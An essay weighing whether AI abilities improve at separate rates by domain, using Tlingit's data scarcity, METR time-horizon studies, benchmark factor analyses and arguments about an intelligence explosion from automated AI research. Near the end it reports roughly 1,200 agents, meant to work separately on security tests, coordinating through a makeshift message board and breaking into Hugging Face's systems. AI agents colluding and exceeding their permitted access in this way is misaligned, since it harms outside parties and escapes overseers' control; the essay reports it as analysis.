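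Related languages can help too. A model trained on Latvian needs much less data to learn Latgalian, which is closely related. Tlingit benefits less because it forms its own branch of the Na-Dene family and shares little obvious vocabulary with its relatives, which are also short of data. Eyak has no highly proficient speakers left, by the state's count, and most of the Athabaskan languages in Alaska have fewer than 200. Transfer from these languages may teach a model to expect long, intricate verbs, but the model would still need Tlingit data to learn the verbs themselves.

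Asking speakers is the only method here that can supply facts missing from every existing record, but it is also the slowest. Suppose all 40 proficient first-language speakers on the state's list spent two hours a week judging sentences, at one a minute. They would produce about 240,000 judgements a year, so a training run that needed a million would take over four years. This work would also reduce the time elders can spend with human learners. Greater intelligence would help a model choose its questions well, as a good field linguist does, so that it needed far fewer answers.

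AI can also speed up the collecting. If a speech recogniser produced drafts good enough to cut transcription from an hour to ten minutes per recorded minute, the Southeast collection would need about 485 hours of transcription instead of 2,900. The translation would still need an elder. Money and software can shorten the wait for data, but the community also has to want the project. Twitchell has said that any use of AI should respect that the language belongs to the Tlingit people.

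### Scarce data or inefficient learning

Wei treats the shortage of Tlingit data as a fact about the world, but it could equally reflect how much data today's models need to learn a language. An older OpenAI speech recogniser's word error rate halved with each sixteenfold increase in a language's training data. On that trend, a language with ten hours of audio would need 160 hours to halve its error rate and 2,560 to halve it again. A better learning method could reduce the amount of data needed for the same improvement.

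The best evidence that models use data inefficiently is the person who learned Kalamang from a book and outperformed the best model of the time using the same materials. The materials therefore contained useful information that the model missed. But translating short sentences with a reference book requires much less knowledge of a language than speaking it, and people who learn to speak a language need more material than that.

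Xeetli.éesh Lyle James, who teaches Lingít (Tlingit) in Juneau, recalls in KTOO's *Tongass Voices* (2026) that some elders spoke only Lingít to him when he was a child. He started learning to speak it at 23, has been learning and teaching it for more than two decades, and says he still makes mistakes all the time. Someone who spends an hour a day in conversation for ten years hears 3,650 hours of a language, 75 times as much as the Southeast collection holds, and can ask what a word means. That is tiny compared with a language model's training data, but far more than anyone has recorded and transcribed in Lingít.

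The two explanations predict different things if researchers find a method that learns as much from one example as today's models learn from a hundred. If inefficient learning is the obstacle, models would get much better at Tlingit and hundreds of other small languages within weeks, without any new recordings. The domain that Wei put last would improve suddenly. If the obstacle is missing data, the same method would also bring a quick improvement, but models still couldn't learn words that were never recorded or understand jokes that nobody explained.

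A fairly cheap experiment could help show whether a model's mistakes come from how it learns or from gaps in its data. Researchers could hide five hours of the Southeast recordings, train a model on the rest, and ask fluent speakers to judge whether a careful student of the other 43.5 hours could have avoided each mistake the model makes on the hidden part. The higher the share of avoidable mistakes, the more likely it is that the problem lies in the learning rather than the data.

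Existing material can probably support a much better translator than anyone has built, but perhaps not a fluent speaker. Wei's example is well chosen because it is about speaking Tlingit. It is less informative about abilities that are useful but imperfect, which are enough for a good deal of paid work.

Researchers can look for a more data-efficient learning method without using Tlingit. They can train a model on only ten hours of Spanish and test it on the thousands of hours they held back. This gives them plenty of clear scores for data-efficient learning, even though there are almost none for the languages that would benefit from it. AI researchers have wanted such a method for a long time, and it may not exist. But if automated researchers found one, progress in an easier domain would make a hard one easier.

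### Which other tasks are like Tlingit

The closest economic parallels are jobs that depend on facts only a few people know or on events that haven't happened yet. A few veteran operators may know how an ageing chemical plant behaves in cold weather but never have written it down. Doctors who treat a disease with only 200 known patients have to wait for more patients to learn more about it. In both cases, a more efficient learner would do better with the existing records, but it could not infer what nobody has observed or recorded.

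Many other tasks also have little training data but are much easier than learning a low-resource language. An obscure programming language may have as little text as Tlingit, but a model can write programs in it and run them. Few texts exist in both Icelandic and Swahili, but each language has plenty of its own text, and English can serve as a bridge. Hospital records and a company's internal documents are absent from most training data because they are private, but a contract can make them available in a day.

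Robotics falls in between. Recordings of robots doing useful work are scarce, but a camera can often show whether a robot has completed a task, such as putting a cup on a shelf, so the robot can practise without a human judge. The speed of physical movement limits how fast it can practise, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace the real robot and objects.

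## Do abilities rise together or separately?

Wei uses his second premise to conclude that each domain has its own rate of progress. The evidence on mathematics, tax work and Tlingit supports only the weaker claim that some domains are harder than others. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at Tlingit may still be improving equally fast at both.

### One ability or many

One possibility is the picture in the five-domain example, a single general ability with a different threshold for each domain. AI then masters the domains at different times, but the same growth lies behind all of them. Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, assumes something like this. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the index predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

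predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Each model has a single C for its results in chemistry, coding and every other domain.

Alternatively, a model may have many abilities that grow at different speeds. Wei's wording requires these different speeds, so it conflicts with the idea of a shared ability.

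Whether abilities rise together or separately, the result is jaggedness, meaning that a model is far better at some tasks than at others that people find no harder. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. For example, a model's horizon today might be 64 minutes in mathematics, 16 minutes in software and one minute in computer use (operating ordinary programs as a person would). If all three depend on a shared ability, each horizon might double every four months. If they improve at separate rates, the horizon might double every three months in mathematics, every four in software and every twelve in computer use.

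| Picture and domain | Two years ago | Today | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ability: mathematics | 1 minute | 64 minutes | 68 hours |
| Shared ability: software | 15 seconds | 16 minutes | 17 hours |
| Shared ability: computer use | 1 second | 1 minute | 64 minutes |
| Separate rates: mathematics | 15 seconds | 64 minutes | 273 hours |
| Separate rates: software | 15 seconds | 16 minutes | 17 hours |
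| Separate rates: computer use | 15 seconds | 1 minute | 4 minutes |

Today's figures are not enough to tell whether abilities rise together or separately. Computer use would reach the present level of mathematics in two years if both depend on a shared ability, but in six if they improve at separate rates, and by then mathematics would be much further ahead.

If one ability drives progress in every domain and starts to grow faster, the delays between domains shrink. If each domain improves independently, a breakthrough in mathematics does not improve computer use. Researchers can test which is true by measuring the same domains over several years, and by checking whether models that are unusually good at one domain for their release date are also unusually good at others. The best evidence would come from training a model on only one domain and seeing what else improves.

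### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) directly compares how fast time horizons grow in different domains. METR had previously measured them only on software and research tasks. The study extended the method to nine existing benchmarks, including science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (MATH and Mock AIME), competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) and computer use (OSWorld and WebArena). It also covered Tesla's self-driving software, using crowd-sourced records of how far cars went before the driver took over.

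Many leaderboards publish only an overall percentage, so METR often had to infer a model's horizon from that score. It estimated how long the tasks take people, assumed that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, as in its own tests, and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score. On this assumption, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about 35% of two-hour tasks.

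In science questions, mathematics and software, the best models had time horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with a horizon that doubled about every 20 months, compared with about three months for the Mock AIME mathematics test. At those rates, Tesla's horizon would grow by about half in a year and the Mock AIME horizon about sixteenfold. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

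Computer use therefore fit the pattern we would expect from a shared ability. But doubling times ranged widely, from two to six months. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every six months grows 16-fold, while one that doubles every two months grows about 4,000-fold. METR warns that each benchmark's result is noisy, so some of this spread is probably error, but the true rates could still differ greatly.

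The Tesla result is weaker evidence for separate rates than it looks. METR thought Tesla's rival Waymo was probably far ahead but lacked the data to include it. Tesla's software is also a different kind of system from the language models in the rest of the study, so its slow improvement is little evidence of how abilities grow within one model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that autonomous vehicles have since been deployed at mass scale, while robots still struggle in unstructured environments.

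AI systems have improved quickly at computer use since the study. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay written when the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, gives a human score of about 73%, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. According to TinyFish (2026), citing Stanford's index, the best AI score rose from 12% to 66% in about a year. If every task took a person 112 seconds, METR's method would give a rise in time horizon from about 11 seconds to four minutes, doubling in under three months. This estimate is crude, but computer use does not appear to be improving at a slower rate of its own.

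METR's later updates, such as *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), mostly cover software and related tasks, so they don't update the whole comparison across domains. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still reports similar exponential trends in other domains and expects time horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### How much one number explains

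Benchmarks on different subjects rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, though Epoch swaps these two figures in its notes on method.

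Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, so it looks like general capability. The second is only borderline distinguishable from noise. Its weights are positive for agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative for vision and advanced mathematics. The paper calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude.

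Other analyses attribute more of the variation to the common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, finds that the leading factor accounts for 74.5% of the variation that twelve benchmarks share. Both papers take their scores from the same company, Artificial Analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with independent data.

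A large common factor would also appear in any sample covering several years if abilities were entirely separate but all improved over time, because later models would be better at everything. To account for this, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) removed the time trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu adjusted for release date in a July 2026 sample of 96 model configurations, the common factor shrank by 14.9 percentage points. Most of the factor remained in both cases, so models that score well for their release date in one area tend to do so in others.

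Benchmark scores that rise together don't establish that a single ability underlies them. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, with a "contingent" world, where developers have to work on each ability separately but customers demand all of them. In the contingent world, a company with more money and better staff could still lead in many domains by paying for work on each, so benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

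Claude's profile is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that the gap in mathematics may be narrowing, with the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 within one point of their general scores. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software can't show whether the two subjects improve at the same rate, because Epoch scales both to rise at the pace of its general index.

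*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares scores on the coding test SWE-bench and the science test GPQA Diamond for 34 models from ten companies. The scores correlate at 0.72, but the slope varies by company, from 0.23 for DeepSeek to 1.15 for Google. These slopes are unreliable because there are so few models per company, but they suggest that a developer's priorities affect which abilities rise together.

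Zhu tested whether a single overall score leaves out useful information by hiding each of twelve benchmarks in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted the hidden scores on tests of professional and agent work slightly better than one factor did. This advantage held under the best-fitting statistical methods but reversed under others. The professional and agent tests did not form their own factor, so the result supports some structure beyond a single factor, but not a separate ability for economically useful tasks.

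Krakauer argues that the common factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, with its share on four benchmarks falling from 92% to 64%. The 64% figure comes from four models, which is too few to show a trend.

### Where progress has accelerated

If one ability drove performance on every measure, a new training method that made it grow faster should speed up progress on all of them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such an acceleration on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on each measure and checked how well they predicted later results.

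Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fitted the data best on those three, one for reasoning models and one for models without reasoning, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Progress had not accelerated on WeirdML V2, where a single line fitted best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML V2 task and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

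This is some of the better evidence for separate rates, but it is limited. WeirdML V2 had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a change. The three accelerating measures also overlap, since the ECI includes mathematics and coding benchmarks. All three lean towards subjects where a computer can check the answers.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines discoveries made by people and AI together, rather than test scores. It compares public records from before and after January 2026 in three areas.

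Reports of security flaws rose sharply in 2026. The project behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. METR could confirm that AI found 18 of those 39. Microsoft was on course to report about 2.5 times as many flaws as in 2025, though only 1.3% of its 2026 reports credit AI. Reports of more serious flaws rose less, and the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly.

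METR thinks mathematical discovery has probably accelerated but finds it hard to measure. Monthly preprints in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, though more preprints don't necessarily mean more discovery. AI also helped resolve three entries on well-known lists of open problems, though one was only half of a two-part problem.

None of the seven series on algorithms showed a clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, with no gain credited to AI. AI set the latest recognised record for training a small image classifier, cutting the time by about 23%, but that was not unusually large compared with earlier improvements.

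The algorithm result suggests that easy verification isn't enough to produce rapid discovery, since timing a program is at least as easy as checking a proof. METR suggests other causes, including heavy spending on finding security flaws. Anthropic alone has pledged up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing them. Some domains may also be harder for language models, and AI companies may keep better algorithms secret. METR's later evidence of faster progress inside Anthropic makes secrecy more plausible. Agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain.

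A single shared ability could also produce these differences. Once it passed the threshold for finding security flaws, discoveries would rise quickly there before they did in domains with higher thresholds. Discovery rates show where AI is already useful, and they can change suddenly even if the underlying ability rises smoothly.

### Is AI becoming less jagged?

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure jaggedness, or how unevenly a model performs across tasks relative to people. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of human scores. They cap the result at three standard deviations in either direction so that one extreme skill doesn't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. It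 is zero when a model's result is the same on every task, whether that is above or below the human average.

The Google DeepMind researchers illustrate J with two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning, which gives a J of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above the human average in mathematics and 0.47 above it in visual reasoning, so J fell to 0.91.

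The mathematics exam made part of this fall likely. AIME has 15 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25. A perfect score would have been only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, so mathematics had little room to rise while visual reasoning caught up. The cap can also lower J. A model more than three standard deviations above the human average in every domain would have a J of zero, even if its lead were much larger in some domains than in others. Morris and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, and two tasks are too few to establish a general trend.

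*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, covers far more tests and includes people as test-takers. It estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. At the end of August 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the best models were probably above every human group in scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not domain experts. If the trend continued, they would match those experts in spring 2027. On long agent tasks, they were roughly level with skilled generalists.

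The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a single ability did. This may be partly because most people find the abstract puzzles easy and the science questions nearly impossible, while models show the opposite pattern. A single number can summarise differences among AI models reasonably well but fail when people are included. The four abilities are also less certain than this result implies, because only 6% of the possible scores exist and the analysis needed extra assumptions to settle on these abilities. Even with those assumptions, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently.

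Some weaknesses have persisted. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) quotes Stanford's remark that models can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but "still can't reliably tell time". TinyFish reports that a leading model reads analogue clocks with 50.1% accuracy, compared with about 90% for people. Meanwhile, models have come close to the human score on OSWorld, a test of computer use.

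People also look for new weaknesses as old ones disappear. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on a complex board game, on which AI seems to struggle to learn from experience. Tests that the best models do badly on attract attention, so AI's abilities could seem as uneven as before even if most gaps were closing. AI has narrowed known gaps with people on several tests, but no one has tracked a broad, fixed set of tasks for long enough to say whether its abilities are becoming more even overall.

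### The domains that nobody tracks

Wei notes that popular benchmarks are mostly easy to verify. METR adds that people may choose to benchmark domains where they expect progress soon. A test on which every model scores near zero for three years is of little use, so benchmark records tend to omit domains where progress is slow. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, barely appear in METR's study.

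This selection makes the common trend poor evidence against Wei. We would expect similar growth rates among mathematics, coding and science questions whether or not much slower domains exist elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra did badly on the tax assignments, but a single result can't show how fast performance is improving. Measuring that would require experts to grade work on the same kind of assignment every year without knowing which model had produced it. Such series are rare because they are slow and expensive to produce.

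The evidence supports Wei's claim that AI is more capable in some domains than others, since METR found time horizons up to 100 times shorter in computer use than in mathematics and software. There is much less support for his claim that abilities improve at different rates. For digital tasks with clear answers, most of the evidence fits a common rate of improvement with some variation, and much of that variation seems to depend on what developers choose to train. Slower improvement is plausible for work that is hard to check, but it is largely unmeasured.

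Where abilities do follow a common trend, a lagging domain may soon reach the leading domain's current level, even if the gap is large. In a contingent world, someone would still have to pay for progress in each domain, so a lagging domain could fall further behind if companies stopped investing in it. Automated researchers could also make that progress much cheaper.

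## Is AI research the only domain that matters?

AI research is itself a domain, and progress in it can speed up progress in all the others. If AI became very good at improving AI, being poor at tax returns and Tlingit would hardly slow it down, because a later model could return to those. This is a more serious objection to Wei's second premise than any doubt about growth rates. On this view, some domains are much harder than others, but the hard ones don't slow overall progress.

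### "Just AI research"

The best-known version of the objection is in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Situational Awareness: "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research". The chapter responds to doubts that AI will transform the world when so many jobs will be hard to automate. It predicts that the systems produced by automated AI research will solve robotics soon afterwards and transform other sciences within years.

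As a reply to Wei, the objection makes three claims:

- An intelligence explosion needs rapid progress only in AI research.
- AI research lies near the easy end of Wei's ordering, because much of it is code with measurable results.
- The systems that come out of it could then master the hard domains.

The first claim is almost true by definition for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, because only skill at building models, not skill at something like plumbing, speeds up the building of the next model. The other two claims are open to doubt. If AI research turns out to be hard, AI will master it late, as with any other difficult domain. If the systems that AI research produces can't master the hard domains, the explosion will stay mostly inside computers.

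Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent defence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work, because it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success, and gives a large competitive advantage to whoever automates it. The companies also know their own work better than anyone else's and have unmatched data on it.

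This self-improvement loop works by enlarging the research workforce. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI reached expert level and cost about as much to run as it does today, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Under full automation, efficiency gains at the present pace would expand that workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

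They also list possible obstacles: diminishing returns to research, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that simply take time, such as long training runs. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion would require. The 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so some of them know the work firsthand and have a stake in how people see it.

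Forethought, where co-author Tom Davidson works, published an essay the same month that divides the future into three phases. In the scaling phase, AI companies continue much as they do now until AI matches people at AI research. In the software intelligence explosion that follows inside data centres, AI's ability at AI research rises very fast, while its ability at "far-flung" tasks may rise much more slowly. In the last phase, broad deployment, AI learns thousands of particular jobs from data about them. Forethought expects the phases to blur into one another.

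The explosion starts roughly when a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Since people and AI are good at different things, the two together might then supply ten times as much thinking as people alone. If thinking accounts for half of research progress and computing power for the rest, software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5). Forethought estimates that AI progress as a whole would be about twice as fast.

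That is roughly the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic in October 2026, when the company said its newest released model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. Either this speed-up comes well before AI matches people, or METR's figure overstates the pace of progress because it covers only well-specified tasks.

### What AI research consists of

AI research contains some of the easiest tasks to check and some of the hardest. The times in the table are rough.

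| Task | What a good answer achieves | Time to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Writing kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations | The same output in less time | Seconds |
| Tuning hyperparameters, such as how far each training step shifts the weights | A better test score after training | Minutes for a small model, weeks for a large one |
| Designing an experiment | A result that answers the question either way | The length of the experiment, plus an expert's reading of it |
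| Judging a result | Others can repeat it and build on it | Weeks to years |
| Choosing a direction | More progress than the alternatives would have brought | Months to years, and nobody sees the alternatives |

The top two tasks meet most of Wei's conditions for easy checking, at least on small models, and AI has improved at them very quickly. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up.

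Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is still fair because the task stayed the same. Over eleven months, models went from achieving less than a skilled person does in a working day to achieving far more, on one part of the job.

Another Anthropic project, which tested whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, came closer to a whole piece of research. A score of zero meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did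 not transfer cleanly to production-size models.

### Two rejected papers

When an AI agent is given a fixed score to improve, much of a researcher's thinking has already been done. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do without one. Conference review is a poor way to judge the agents' work because its verdicts are erratic. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The team instead gave agents research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked researchers who had written the submissions to grade the results.

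Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given two research problems. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built for. For each problem, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own thinking, rented chips for experiments, and web access.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the team had to fix only one fault, in the software that ran the agents. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

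The agents had ideas, and both graders said the early hypotheses resembled their own first attempts. The agents started with their most ambitious idea, but they tried it on a small or artificial dataset, dropped it when the result disappointed, and moved on to a less interesting one. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the AI reviewer built into the set-up never accepted a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

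A second attempt at the table question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly, although that agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, but their expectations don't seem to have decided the outcome. Nine of eleven collaborators predicted beforehand that the agents would get stuck on technical errors they couldn't resolve, and they were wrong. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. Newer models have not entirely overcome the weakness. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

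Anthropic argues that open-ended research matters less than researchers like to think. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, people make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the sort of work Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. METR's findings at Anthropic partly support the company's argument, since progress there seems to have accelerated while people still chose the directions. But by Amdahl's law, the work left to people limits how much progress can accelerate.

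Models might also be trained to have good judgement. The AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human graders found, though they buried the fatal ones among minor complaints. If a model could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use it as a verifier to train other models. These two papers can't show whether such a model exists, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

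Anthropic has tested judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A copy of Claude that knew how the session ended then compared the answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been a strong one, models did better only about 20% of the time. Someone who always followed the model would therefore avoid some wrong turns but also often replace strong choices with worse ones, because they couldn't know in advance which kind of moment they were facing.

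So only part of AI research, the engineering, is already near the easy end. Choosing and judging are closer to the tax assignments, where checks exist but are slow and expensive. AI companies have an advantage with their own research that they lack in accountancy. As Forethought points out, they can watch every failure as it happens and have experts on hand to write demonstrations and tests.

### Lossy self-improvement

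Nathan Lambert, who trains language models himself, predicts in his Interconnects essay that AI will take over much of this work, starting with engineering, then minor experiments and even some decisions about model design. He still doesn't expect a fast takeoff. He argues that a runaway process assumes that models keep producing models, that each new model brings a larger improvement than the last, and that the loop keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects the loop to exist but lose efficiency, which he calls "lossy self-improvement".

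The efficiency condition is stricter than it needs to be. A loop can waste a good deal and still speed up, as long as each round takes less time than the one before. To prevent acceleration, the losses would have to grow with each round. Lambert thinks they will, citing the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the closer science comes to understanding intelligence, the harder the next step gets. Lambert's case therefore depends on whether his three sources of friction get worse as AI improves.

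One argument is that the research machines can do on their own has too narrow a target. An agent can lower a model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, but people do not always find the resulting model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together without letting one measure improve at the expense of the rest. Lambert remembers the excitement over automatic model design during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but says it never changed his job. He also predicted that progress on PostTrainBench, the test in which agents train small models, would soon become a distorted measure.

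The best score there has indeed risen sharply, from 9.9% in September 2025 to 44.7% by August 2026, according to Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026). The August score came from Locus, a system that Intology built around Claude Opus 5. Without Locus, Opus 5 scored 34.1%. Measured against the benchmark's original reference scores, Locus closed about 85% of the gap between untrained models and the developers' own versions, compared with 36% in March. But Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. If so, an agent that has closed 85% of the gap may have overcome less than a tenth of the difficulty.

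The August 2026 study of ten kinds of bad behaviour is better evidence against him, because a method had to do well on several benchmarks at once instead of improving a single score. Those benchmarks still cover only a small part of what a company wants from a general model.

Lambert considers the limits on parallel work the biggest obstacle. A company may soon have the equivalent of 10,000 remote workers in a data centre, but they are copies or near-copies, so they tend to try the same things. One researcher can use three or four agents well, and some can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem.

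Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* observes that standard growth models assume any number of researchers can work in parallel. It calls this assumption implausible but still concludes that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion, though its timing is harder to forecast.

Much depends on whether extra agents add less and less or eventually add nothing. If output grew with the square root of their number, 10,000 agents would do the work of 100, and a million would do the work of 1,000. A company with enough chips would still gain by adding agents, though inefficiently. If output stopped rising at 10,000 agents, a company running a million would get nothing from the other 990,000. Lambert writes of a "strict saturation", which suggests a ceiling, but gives no evidence of where it lies. Even with a firm ceiling on the number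 of useful agents, output could still rise if each agent became faster or better.

An incident at OpenAI suggests that large groups of agents can organise themselves on some tasks. Chan and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately on security tests coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, research rarely gives as clear a signal of success as breaking into a computer does.

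Lambert's remaining source of friction is the contest over resources. People decide who gets the chips, and he doubts they will give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of computing to run experiments on their own. He admits that this alone has little effect on the pace. Competition between companies also pushes the other way, since a company that gives its AI systems too few chips for research may fall behind.

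However, a fixed delay matters more as a loop gets faster. Anthropic has promised to keep a new model away from capabilities research for 14 days, which would add about 8% to a six-month cycle but nearly half to a one-month cycle. The delay would therefore slow the loop most when slowing it is most needed, provided the company still follows the rule when doing so holds back its research more.

Lambert disagrees with Forethought most deeply about new paradigms. He thinks AI will make the industry superb at "hill climbing", the steady improvement of known methods, but worries that this won't produce the next paradigm. If he and Anthropic are both right, automated research would bring very rapid progress within the present approach, followed by a wait of unknown length for a new one. The level of capability AI could reach before that wait would then matter more than how fast it got there.

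### Data in each phase

Whether such a system could go on to master the hard domains depends heavily on data. In Transformer in July 2026, former GovAI researcher Tom Reed argued that data would slow the process, beginning with AI research itself. Much of what AI researchers know, he argues, was never written down, including how to choose experiments, coordinate dozens of projects, or run a computer cluster the size of a small city. If every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he thinks it would take months to collect enough data to begin, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use this kind of data would take longer still. Such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

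People who produce training data report a similar shortage. Peter McIntyre's company builds practice environments that teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. The work requires experts in attacking AI systems, and he says only a limited number are available to hire.

Forethought largely concedes this for the scaling phase. It finds plenty of data on code but much less that demonstrates research taste. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, companies may have to build training material for most parts of a large and varied job. The two rejected papers fit this account well, since the agents did best at the work with the most examples and scores.

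It predicts smaller delays once AI matches people at research. One is a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of explanations, tutorials and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a few AI-written papers will not make up for that while models learn so inefficiently. AI might therefore fall behind people at using the methods it has just invented, even if it equals them at using older ones.

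The limited quality of human work causes another delay. Companies now improve their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts for good examples. Once AI surpasses the experts, it has to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking much longer about each one.

Forethought argues that both delays make every step longer, but that progress still accelerates. Suppose that AI would otherwise take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes six weeks. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

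The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the handicap is the same at every step. Forethought argues that it is, because AI lacks a library of human work for every new paradigm, whether it is the first or the fifth. A constant handicap is plausible for the missing library but less obvious for research taste, which has to keep up with a field that moves faster each month. A reader commenting on the essay asks whether an explosion is possible before AI learns as efficiently as people do, since a researcher at a moving frontier has to acquire judgement from very few examples.

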